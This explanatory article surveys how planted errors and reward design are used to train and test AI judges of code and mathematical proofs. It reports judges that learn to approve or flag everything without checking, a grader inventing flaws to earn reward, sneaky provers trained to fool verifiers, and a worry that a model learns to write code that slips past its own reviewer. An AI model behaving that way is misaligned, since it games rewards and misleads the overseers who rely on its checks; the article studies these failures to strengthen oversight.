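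The team tested whether the altered code was easy to recognise by training other models to detect it. Small models did poorly, but larger ones did steadily better. A judge that learned to detect tampering could catch planted errors without checking whether the code was correct.

#### Models that insert bugs

More recent systems have models insert the bugs. Wei and colleagues train one model in two roles, as an injector that adds bugs to real projects and as a solver that repairs them. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the injector's reward for a valid bug is

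1 − 1.8s, when s is between 0 and 1

The injector's reward is −0.8 if the solver always or never repairs the bug, and −1 if the bug is invalid. The injector gets 0.82 for a bug that the solver repairs 10% of the time, but only 0.1 for one it repairs half the time. It therefore learns to make bugs that are hard but not impossible to fix.

When Wei and colleagues asked the model to insert a bug, it mostly made superficial one-line changes. Asking it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past improvements worked better for training. The full method raised the model's scores by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software tasks.

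*SWE-growth* (2026) trains a separate model, the injector, to plant bugs, using tasks that the repairing model recently failed. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) found that rewards based only on tests can lead an injector to produce unrealistic bugs.

All three systems mainly train a model to repair code. The solver in Wei and colleagues' system is given the tests that the repaired code must pass, so it doesn't have to work out whether the code is faulty. A judge does, and training it only on faulty programs can leave it unable to approve correct ones, as happened in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment.

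*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives more direct evidence that inserted bugs can help a model check code. Its training reward uses mutants, which are programs with small deliberate alterations. Without the mutants, the precision of the agent's verifier fell from 41.7% to 29.5%, and the share of tasks it solved on the first attempt fell from 43.0% to 38.1%. Precision also fell, to 33.0%, when the reward gave credit for mutants that merely crashed. For the same reason, an operator who plants errors should probably avoid ones that cause crashes, which are too easy to notice.

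#### Training judges on natural errors

Known errors can also come from models' own failed attempts at writing code. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, had eight models attempt programming-contest problems and ran the solutions to see which passed all the tests. They then trained judges to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any. Random guessing would succeed about 32% of the time.

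The results for their largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, depended on how the wrong programs differed from the correct one.

| Programs in the list | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| From weaker models, wrong ones pass at most 50% of tests | 88.0% |
| From stronger models, wrong ones pass at most 50% of tests | 83.7% |
| From weaker models, wrong ones pass 70–90% of tests | 66.8% |

A nearly correct program was much harder to reject than a badly wrong one, while the strength of the model that wrote it made little difference. This may help explain why Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to spot, since those errors may be closer to correct. The result also suggests that an operator should record how many tests a program fails because of each planted error, since recall will be higher on obvious errors than on subtle ones.

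Natural errors avoid the problem of imitation, but they can only be used where tests are thorough enough to identify them. The training also leaves out the central decision in the verifier's dilemma. Every list contains exactly one correct program, so a judge can't approve everything and never has to set a threshold for approval.

### Budget and silence in OpenAI's reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues tested how the computing budget affects recall by running their reviewer with different budgets on faults that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the severe faults even with a small fraction of the computing that Codex had used to write the code. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms.

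But recall was lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people at every budget, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. An operator who shortens reviews to save money would therefore lose the most recall on model-written code, which people are also least likely to have read closely.

One possible reason is that the reviewer and the generator use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that the model could learn to write code that gets past its own review. They watch for this by comparing how often authors act on the reviewer's comments on Codex's code and on code written by people. They consider the rates (46% for Codex and 53% for people) similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works. But those rates count only the faults that the reviewer reported, so they would look the same if it had begun to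 miss a whole class of faults in Codex's code.

The budget test has a related weakness, as Trębacz and colleagues partly acknowledge. It contains only faults that a reviewer has already caught, which probably makes recall look too high. The bugs in CriticGPT's training had the opposite bias, because contractors looked for ones that a critic had missed. An operator who plants errors for measurement should choose them without consulting any judge.

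A reviewer may also detect a fault without reporting it. OpenAI's reviewer favours precision over recall, though Trębacz and colleagues can adjust the balance with instructions to report only the most certain and critical faults, as many findings as possible, or something in between. GitHub has a similar policy, and Copilot makes no comments in 29% of its reviews.

A mild planted error may fall below the reviewer's threshold for reporting. Charging $5 too much on orders of exactly $50 is a real bug, but a reviewer told to mention only critical problems might reasonably leave it out. To find out whether the reviewer missed the error or left it out, the operator can have it review the same change again with instructions to list everything it finds. If the error appears in the second review, the threshold is the more likely explanation, and giving the reviewer more computing power may not help.

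## Planting errors in mathematics

An operator can confirm a planted bug in code by running a test, but a mathematical argument can't be run. If the problem has a known answer, the operator can compare the solution's answer with it. In a written proof, someone has to show that the altered step fails. Software can find any invalid step in a proof written in a formal language, but the judge still has to decide whether the formal theorem is the one its author meant.

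### Problems with a known answer

Suppose a problem asks how many pairs of real numbers x and y satisfy x² = xy and x + y = 10. A correct solution rewrites the first equation as x(x − y) = 0, so either x = 0 or x = y. This gives two pairs, (0, 10) and (5, 5).

To plant an error, an operator can replace that step with "divide both sides by x, so x = y". This division is invalid when x could be zero, and it loses the pair (0, 10). The altered solution concludes that there is only one pair. The operator knows this is wrong without asking an expert to read the solution.

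As in Truebit, however, a judge can catch the error by working out the answer and comparing, without reading the argument. That is a good check if the operator cares only about the answer. But if the operator later wants the judge to grade proofs, or solutions to problems the judge can't solve, high recall on these planted errors would be weak evidence that it can find a faulty step.

Suppose the problem instead asks for the largest possible value of xy. The two pairs give 0 and 25, so the correct answer is 25. The altered solution finds only the pair (5, 5) but also answers 25, so a judge that only compares answers will approve it.

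### Training a model to write convincing errors

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write convincing but wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. They used models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, had to solve the problem correctly in its "helpful" role and reach a wrong answer convincingly in its "sneaky" role. A smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct.

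The training went in rounds, each with two phases:

1. The verifier started afresh and learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones. It trained on equal numbers of each, written by the original model and the provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover wrote a batch of solutions to each problem. A program compared their answers with the known ones, and the verifier scored them.

The prover's reward depended on both results. The table gives examples for the sneaky role.

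| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5 above the batch average | 1.5 |
| Correct | 1.5 above the batch average | −1.5 |
| Either | Below the batch average | −1 |

In the helpful role, the rewards for wrong and correct solutions are the other way round.

The theorem in *It Takes Two* doesn't apply to this game, because half of the prover's assignments are to produce errors and the verifier loses nothing by checking. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for idealised provers, a verifier that commits to its strategy first is in equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them all and rejects every wrong solution. Real language models don't meet their theorem's assumptions, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

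The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifier from each round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round.

The planted errors also became subtler. The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single slip, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. People checking solutions under a time limit caught fewer of the later errors, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Checkers became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right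 answer, but that model's solutions eventually became almost unreadable.

In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. An operator who uses one model both to plant errors and to judge them might therefore get errors that the model tends to miss.

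The other failure came from a reward that prioritised giving the right kind of answer over convincing the verifier. Training went less well, possibly because the sneaky and helpful roles developed different styles, which would let a verifier tell their solutions apart without checking the mathematics. A judge might learn to recognise tampered code in a similar way.

The bug injector that Wei and colleagues later trained for code serves much the same purpose as the sneaky prover. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) applied a similar framework to debate, in which two models argue before a judge. The original method needs known answers, because without them the program can't check whether a sneaky solution is wrong.

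### Written proofs

A written proof often has no final answer to compare, so the altered step needs a separate proof that it is wrong. For example, whether dividing by x is an error depends on the task. In each task below, x² = xy and x + y = 10.

| Task | Effect of dividing by x | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Count the pairs | Wrong answer | The known answer, 2 |
| Prove that xy is at most 25 | Invalid step, true conclusion | x = 0 and y = 10 meet the conditions, but x ≠ y |
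| Prove that x = y, given that x > 0 | None, because the step is valid | None, so discard the alteration |

Changing the signs in an equation does not always make it wrong. For example, x² − xy = 0 and xy − x² = 0 are equivalent, so replacing one with the other plants no error.

In the second task, the counterexample proves that the step is invalid but not that the error is serious. One sentence would repair the proof: "If x = 0, then xy = 0, which is less than 25." On the scale Shao and colleagues used, an expert might give the altered proof 0.5 for a minor error. A judge that approved it may have detected the gap but treated it as too small to report. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand whether such gaps count as errors, and either ask an expert to grade each altered proof or plant errors where the missing case takes substantial work to prove.

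A false theorem is a stronger certificate that a proof contains an error. If the operator deletes "given that x > 0" from the third task, the pair (0, 10) refutes the claim that x = y. Every proof of that claim must then be wrong, and nobody has to decide whether the error is easy to repair, because no repair exists. The drawback is that a judge can again take a shortcut by trying a few values, discovering that the claim is false and rejecting the proof without reading it.

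A judge should get credit for catching a planted error only if it names the faulty step. Rejecting the solution is weak evidence that the judge found the error, since the judges that Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested on ProcessBench flagged many correct solutions. A judge that is rewarded for naming flaws should also be penalized for reporting flaws that don't exist.

#### Errors labelled by experts

*FindTheFlaws* is a group of datasets containing long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or found errors in and described. Recchia and colleagues asked several models to decide whether each solution was flawed and, if so, to describe the error. Another model then compared that description with the expert's.

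The table gives the best scores on two of the datasets, one with questions that require mathematical or scientific theorems and one with graduate-level science questions.

| Dataset | Flawed solutions | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Describing the error | Describing it with a correct solution to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 of 190 | 0.87 | 87% | 91% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 of 382 | 0.80 | 69% | 79% |

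F1 combines precision and recall, here for recognising correct solutions. Half of the solutions in each set are correct, so a judge that approved everything would score 0.67. A score of 0.80 is only 0.13 higher.

The last column comes from showing OpenAI's o3 the correct and flawed solutions together and asking it to describe the first error. Even with this help, its description didn't match the expert's for about a fifth of the science solutions. Recchia and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguity about where an error begins. So an operator who counts a planted error as caught only when the judge's description matches the label will somewhat underestimate recall.

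Rejecting a solution and finding its error were also different skills. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at describing the errors. This could happen if a judge sometimes solved the problem itself and noticed only that its answer differed from the solution's, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

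Judges had the most trouble with faulty reasoning that led to a right conclusion. One dataset contains arguments about whether a program is correct. The best model identified the flaw in 77% of the flawed arguments overall, but in only 40% of those that reached the right verdict. Human experts identified the flaw in 26% of that harder group, and they often disagreed, so some of these flaws may be open to dispute.

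The altered solution that still reaches 25 contains an error of this kind. Such errors are the best test of whether a judge reads the argument, but they are the hardest to label reliably. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so current judges may do much better.

### Proofs that software can check

Lean is a programming language in which people can write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks every step. For example, to cancel x from both sides of x² = xy, a Lean proof must include a proof that x isn't zero. The kernel would therefore reject the planted error in the earlier examples.

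These checks usually take little compute. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one kernel can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. When checking takes so little compute, it is worthwhile even if errors are extremely rare. The verifier's dilemma therefore disappears for the proof itself, and the operator doesn't need to plant errors in it.

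Checking some proofs still takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of code and asked a mathematician to examine the code. The mathematician's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

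Kernels can also contain bugs, and AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, so that users can check a proof with several independent programs. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method never accepts a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Its creator, Breitner, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless asked to. When Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

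#### Planting a misstatement

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement says what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean, it can look like this:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (`ℕ`) include zero. Without the conditions `a > 0` and `b > 0`, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Xena uses this mistake as an example because the faulty statement still compiles and looks right at first glance.

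An operator could plant this misstatement or others like it.

| Change to the statement | Case that exposes the change | Can a valid proof exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop `a > 0` and `b > 0` | a = b = c = 0, n = 3 | No, but a disproof can |
| Replace `n ≥ 3` with `n = 3` | n = 5 | Yes |
| Add the condition `n < 3` | Every case | Yes, because no n meets both conditions |

If the generator is trying to prove the theorem, its failure often reveals a dropped condition, since a false statement can't be proved. If the generator is looking for a counterexample, the same mistake is dangerous, because it could submit a = b = c = 0 and the kernel would correctly accept this as a disproof of the faulty statement. Counterexamples are common in AI mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026.

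Lean can confirm that dropping the condition introduces an error, because it can check the counterexample. The version restricted to n = 3 is true, as is the full theorem, so no formal proof can show that the restriction is an error. A person has to recognise that the restricted version covers fewer cases.

#### What it costs to check a statement

Some statements take far more work to check than others. One of OpenAI's results concerns where the Riemann zeta function can be zero. Its paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A mathematician who knows Lean could read those lines quickly.

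The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in October 2026. According to a Xena post, about 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the groups on the list, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. The author argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

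That argument covers only some mistakes. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. If a definition were loose enough to let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

The verifier's dilemma returns when a judge has to check the statement, because reading thousands of lines of definitions takes a lot of work. Planted misstatements could show whether the judge reads the definitions, as long as it can't compare the code with an unaltered copy.

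Mismatches between papers and their Lean code are not always rare, however. OpenAI's release in October 2026 contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a judge that treated the presence of Lean code as proof of the main result would have been wrong about 13% of the time. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

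Judges may have to make this comparison more and more often. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that AI now lets mathematicians check their own papers in Lean, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model.

### How often AI-written mathematics is wrong

OpenAI's manuscripts also give some idea of how rare errors are in finished work. The company withdrew three of the 722 within a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

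If each repair concerned a different manuscript, readers had found faults in 17 of the 722, or about 2.4%. This is close to the 2% in the 10,000-output example, but it is a minimum, because people can't carefully read hundreds of research papers in four days. The 2.4% also includes both serious errors and repairable ones. OpenAI withdrew only three manuscripts, or 0.4%, because of serious errors in that time.

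None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI had warned that some results without a formal proof might be wrong, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises more formal proofs as it obtains them. Until then, a judge of written proofs is most useful for the manuscripts without formal proofs, so an operator should plant most errors in work of that kind.

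Checking these manuscripts can take more effort than producing them. OpenAI says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. An expert may need much longer than three hours to check a difficult research paper. In a blockchain, by contrast, checking normally takes no more effort than the original work.

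The withdrawals also show how one error can affect several papers. The wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others depended on the affected construction. A judge that read only one of the dependent manuscripts might have found every new step valid. To test whether a judge checks the results a paper relies on, an operator could plant an error in the earlier paper and ask the judge about the later one.

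#### Before anyone selects the results

The error rate was probably much higher before OpenAI chose what to publish. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. It didn't say how the other attempts failed. The model may have reported that it couldn't solve most problems, or it may have written many wrong proofs that a later check rejected.

The difference greatly affects how many of the proofs a judge accepts are wrong. Suppose the model wrote a convincing but wrong proof for a third of the other 3,628 problems, and all 372 published results were correct. The judge would then have seen 1,209 wrong proofs and 372 correct ones, so about 76% of the candidates would have been wrong. With the careful judge's recall of 80% and false-alarm rate of 5%, it would have accepted 242 wrong proofs and 353 correct ones, so about 41% of the accepted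 proofs would have been wrong. To reduce that share to 2.4%, the judge would have needed a recall of about 99.3%.

At that stage, the lazy strategy would be to reject everything. Yang and colleagues saw a verifier learn to do this when about 75% of its training solutions were wrong. Planting more errors among the candidates would make that strategy more accurate. The operator could better test whether the judge was still checking by adding proofs known to be correct and counting how many it rejected.

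## What a larger reward for catching errors does to a model

A developer training a judge can imitate Truebit's jackpot by giving a larger reward for each error the judge catches. The larger reward makes checking more worthwhile, but it also makes flagging worthwhile when the judge is less sure. The judge may then catch more errors just by flagging more outputs, correct and incorrect alike. In one common training method, the size of the reward often makes no difference.

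### How the reward sets the threshold

Suppose a judge in training receives these rewards:

| | Output is wrong | Output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | J | −F |
| Judge approves | 0 | A |

If the chance that an output is wrong is q, flagging earns qJ − (1 − q)F on average and approving earns (1 − q)A. Flagging earns more when

q > (A + F) / (J + A + F)

With J and A both 1 and no penalty for false alarms, the threshold is 50%. Raising J to 99 lowers it to 1%, so the model's expected reward is higher if it flags an output that has a 98% chance of being correct than if it accepts it.

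Now suppose the judge can check an output perfectly, but doing so subtracts C from its reward. If a share p of outputs are wrong, checking earns pJ + (1 − p)A − C on average. This is more than the judge would earn by approving everything if C is below pJ, and more than it would earn by flagging everything if C is below (1 − p)(A + F). Raising J makes only the first condition easier to meet.

If 2% of outputs are wrong, A is 1 and F is 0, the second condition holds only when C is below 0.98, however large the jackpot J is. If J is above 49, flagging everything also earns a higher average reward than approving everything. The table shows the average reward per output when C is 2.

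| | J = 20, F = 0 | J = 200, F = 0 | J = 200, F = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | **0.98** | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Flag everything | 0.40 | **4.00** | −4.82 |
| Check everything | −0.62 | 2.98 | **2.98** |

A larger reward for catching errors moves the judge from approving everything without checking to flagging everything without checking. Checking becomes the best policy once a penalty for false alarms, F, is added, which serves the same purpose as Truebit's deposits. Raising A, the reward for approving a correct output, from 1 to 10 would have the same effect on the judge's choices, because only the sum of A and F matters.

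An imperfect judge beats both lazy policies over a narrower range of J than a perfect judge does. With A at 1, F at 0 and nothing deducted for checking, the range for the judge from the 10,000-output example (80% recall, 5% false alarms) is about 3 to 233. If its recall fell to 17%, as it might with a stronger generator, the range would shrink to about 14 to 56. A penalty of 9 for false alarms would multiply all these limits by ten.

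The developer shouldn't choose J just to encourage checking, because J also affects the threshold, which should reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does to the operator. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, J should be ten times A + F. To encourage checking without moving the threshold, the developer can raise J, A and F in the same proportion, which has the same effect as reducing the effort each check takes.

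### When training ignores the size of the reward

By this reasoning, a tenfold reward for catching an error should affect the threshold in the same way as ten times as many errors of the same kind, but training doesn't always have that effect.

GRPO, the method used to train several of the collapsed judges described earlier, compares each verdict's reward with the average for its group. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces each verdict. *FairJudge* (2026), for example, trained an LLM judge this way.

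Suppose the judge gives eight verdicts on a wrong output and flags it twice.

| | J = 1 | J = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.25 | 250 |
| Standard deviation | 0.433 | 433 |
| Advantage of flagging | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Advantage of approving | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The jackpot is a thousand times larger, but the update is identical. In general, if k of G verdicts flag a wrong output, the average reward is kJ/G and the standard deviation is J√(k(G − k))/G. Dividing by the standard deviation removes J:

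advantage of flagging = √((G − k)/k)

advantage of approving = −√(k/(G − k))

*AdsWorldEngine* (2026), which describes an advertising system that includes trained judges, gives this derivation for any two rewards. The derivation therefore also applies to correct outputs, where the rewards are A and −F, so the penalty for false alarms disappears along with the larger reward for catching errors.

Under standard GRPO, the judge's decision then depends on how many outputs of each kind it sees. Suppose 10% of a set of outputs are wrong and the judge can't tell which. With J at 99, A at 1 and F at 0, it would earn the most by flagging them all. But each correct output pushes the judge towards approval as hard as each wrong one pushes it towards flagging. Since correct outputs are nine times as common, the judge learns to approve the whole set. The threshold for flagging is effectively a 50% chance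 of error, whatever the values of J, A and F.

#### What works instead of a jackpot

A developer can raise the share of incorrect outputs in the training data by planting more errors. If 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, adding 9,600 wrong ones would make correct and incorrect outputs equally common.

The alternative is to multiply the advantages on wrong outputs by a weight, w, which lowers the effective threshold to 1/(1 + w). A weight of 49 would balance the correct and wrong outputs in the original 10,000. *TARS* (2026) uses weights of this kind to help a model recognise rare classes of image, and *RL Tango* reweights verdicts for a similar purpose. The weight must be applied after the division, because a weight on the reward would cancel just as J does. The judge probably learns more from planted errors, because it trains on thousands of different errors instead of the same 200 with a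 larger weight.

*RULE* (2025), which used GRPO to make a model forget selected material, describes the division as a way to stop the more common class from dominating training. The division corrects for differences in reward size but not for one class having 49 times as many items.

A jackpot also has no effect on errors the judge never catches. If the judge flags a subtle error once in a hundred attempts, there is about an 8% chance that any of its eight verdicts will flag it. The other 92% of the time, all eight verdicts get no reward and the judge learns nothing from that error. Truebit's verifiers can respond to an announced jackpot before they have won one, but a model in training learns only from rewards it has received.

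#### A penalty for length

The cancellation is exact only when a group contains just two different rewards, and a penalty for long answers can add a third. Suppose this penalty lowers the reward for a full check by 0.03, and the judge's eight verdicts on a wrong output come from four full checks, two of which find the error, and four quick approvals. The table shows how much higher the average advantage is for a full check than for a quick approval.

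| J | Lead of full checks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.15 |

The size of the jackpot matters here when it is close to the size of the penalty, but raising it from 1 to 1,000 adds almost nothing. With only two verdicts per item, the jackpot's size only determines which verdict earns more. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

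The penalty does more harm on correct outputs. If all eight verdicts approve a correct output, half of them after a full check, their rewards differ only because of length. The division enlarges this tiny difference to 2, in favour of quick approvals. With 98 correct outputs for every two wrong ones, training would push the judge strongly towards quick approvals. This would happen even with a reward of 1,000 for catching an error, although full checks would then earn about 10 more per output on average.

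#### Leaving out the division

Some developers use Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation, usually for reasons unrelated to jackpots. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the division gives too much influence to items on which nearly all verdicts agree and too little to items on which they split evenly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that dividing by a very small number can also make training unstable.

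Without the division, the advantages in the eight-verdict example are 0.75J for flagging and −0.25J for approving. The jackpot and the penalty for false alarms again affect training as intended, and the threshold formula applies. But a very large J would let a few rare errors dominate the updates they appear in, which could itself make training unstable.

*AdsWorldEngine* took this approach to train a judge that decides whether a conversation should include an advertisement. The reward was 1 for a correct decision, −1 for a missed opportunity and −2 for an unwanted advertisement. The judge had a 39% lower false-positive rate than GPT-5 following a prompt, and recognised just as many real opportunities. An earlier version, trained only to imitate labelled examples, had cut false positives by 75% but recognised 17% fewer opportunities. The comparison doesn't include standard GRPO, so it doesn't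 test the algebraic argument against the division.

The division can also distort the training of a judge that reports a probability instead of a verdict. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that when outcomes are uncertain, the division biases the training signal and makes models overconfident. Standard GRPO is therefore risky for an operator who wants to set a threshold on those probabilities.

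### Rewarding only flaws that exist

A judge can also earn a reward for the right verdict while giving a false reason. Shao and colleagues noticed this in their grader of mathematical proofs. When a proof was flawed, the grader could receive full reward for the right grade even if it invented the flaw it cited.

They added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts first rated the grader's analyses by whether the alleged flaws existed and justified the grade. The team then trained another model, the meta-verifier, to give these ratings. The grader's new reward was a product:

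reward = format × accuracy of the grade × rating of the analysis

The format term is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Suppose a proof deserves a 0. The grader gets a reward of 1 if it scores the proof 0 and names a real flaw, but no reward if the meta-verifier rates its analysis 0 because the flaw is invented.

A judge that flags everything and makes up its reasons would therefore lose most of its reward, as it would with a deposit. A deposit penalizes false alarms on correct outputs, while the second check withholds the reward for correctly flagging an error without a valid reason. The second check also works under standard GRPO, because it changes which answers in a group receive more reward, and GRPO's division removes only the size of the difference.

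After this change, the average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades remained as accurate as before. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the grader had learned to get high ratings from it. Shao and colleagues argue that a model can judge an alleged flaw more easily than it can find one. For code, a failing test can check an alleged flaw in place of a meta-verifier, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, where a program confirmed each bug.

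The second check later replaced human graders in preparing training data. The grader analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a flaw. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest grade were upheld, the proof received that grade. If no reported flaw was upheld, the proof received a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

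Shao and colleagues also rewarded the proof generator for finding its own errors. The generator graded each proof it wrote, and its reward was 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A flawed proof that deserved a 0 earned 0.24 if the self-assessment described the flaw correctly, and nothing if it rated the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earned 1, so the generator couldn't gain by making errors just to report them.

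### Promising a reward in the prompt

A model receives no reward after training, but an operator can still promise one in the prompt. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested promises and threats on five models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. They offered tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars, or threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or shut it down. With each prompt, the models answered 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times each.

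The promises and threats had no meaningful overall effect. Accuracy on individual questions rose by up to 36 percentage points or fell by up to 35, with no reliable way to predict which questions would improve. A story about paying for a mother's cancer treatment raised one model's score on the engineering questions by nearly 10 points. An email threatening a shutdown lowered some scores because the models replied to the email instead of answering the question.

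These models date from 2024 and 2025, and none was judging another model's work. The promised rewards were also for right answers in general. A larger reward for catching errors would change which mistake is worse, and a model could respond to that without becoming more accurate.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested something closer to this with 12 versions of small open models. The prompt for each question included the scoring rule: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for declining to answer. A model that followed the rule would answer only when its chance of being right was above t.

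When the prompt also told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the share of questions they declined at t = 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. In another test, Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04.

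Larger models may respond somewhat more. Moon cites work by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined more questions as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had declined every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models answered almost every question even when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was high enough that they should usually have declined. These experiments suggest that the wording of the options matters more than the size of the stated reward, but they all involved answering questions, so they are indirect evidence about judges.

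An operator can avoid the problem by setting the threshold outside the model. The judge reports how likely an output is to be wrong, and a program flags the output if that probability is above (A + F)/(J + A + F). Raising J then never reduces the number of flags. The method still needs accurate probabilities, which usually means correcting the model's estimates against labelled examples. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, the outside threshold at t = 0.75 did worse than telling the models they could abstain.

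### The curl bug bounty

The bug bounty for curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, shows what can happen when people earn large rewards for finding real errors and lose little for false claims. From April 2019, researchers could earn roughly $500 for reporting a minor security hole and almost $5,000 for a serious one. Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads much of its development, reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000.

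In the first five and a half years, 15% of the 477 reports described real vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs and 65% described neither. Language models then made it easy to produce long, convincing reports about problems that didn't exist. In 2025, fewer than 5% of reports described real vulnerabilities.

Each report took three or four members of the security team at least half an hour. The team therefore spent at least 10 to 13 person-hours per real vulnerability when 15% of reports were confirmed, and at least 30 to 40 when 5% were.

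The penalty for a false report was a lower reputation score on HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, and new users could escape it by opening another account. If an AI-written report had one chance in 200 of earning $500, it would earn $2.50 on average, probably more than it cost to write. A $3 fee, refunded for valid reports, would have made such reports unprofitable.

People suggested a fee, but Stenberg rejected it. Handling payments from many countries would have taken a lot of work, and a fee would have kept out some people with real findings. It also seemed hostile for an open project. Truebit can require deposits because its verifiers already trade in its currency, but a volunteer project can't collect them as easily. Instead of charging a fee, the curl project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

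#### After the bounty

Reports fell sharply in the first weeks, though the project had also changed reporting systems, which may explain part of the drop. The project returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* that by late May it was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate.

This time the reports were much better. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report had involved AI to some extent. Asked what the project had done to improve the reports, Stenberg replied that it had changed nothing and the tools had improved. The October 2026 release fixed 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026), a quarter of the number the bounty had found in almost seven years.

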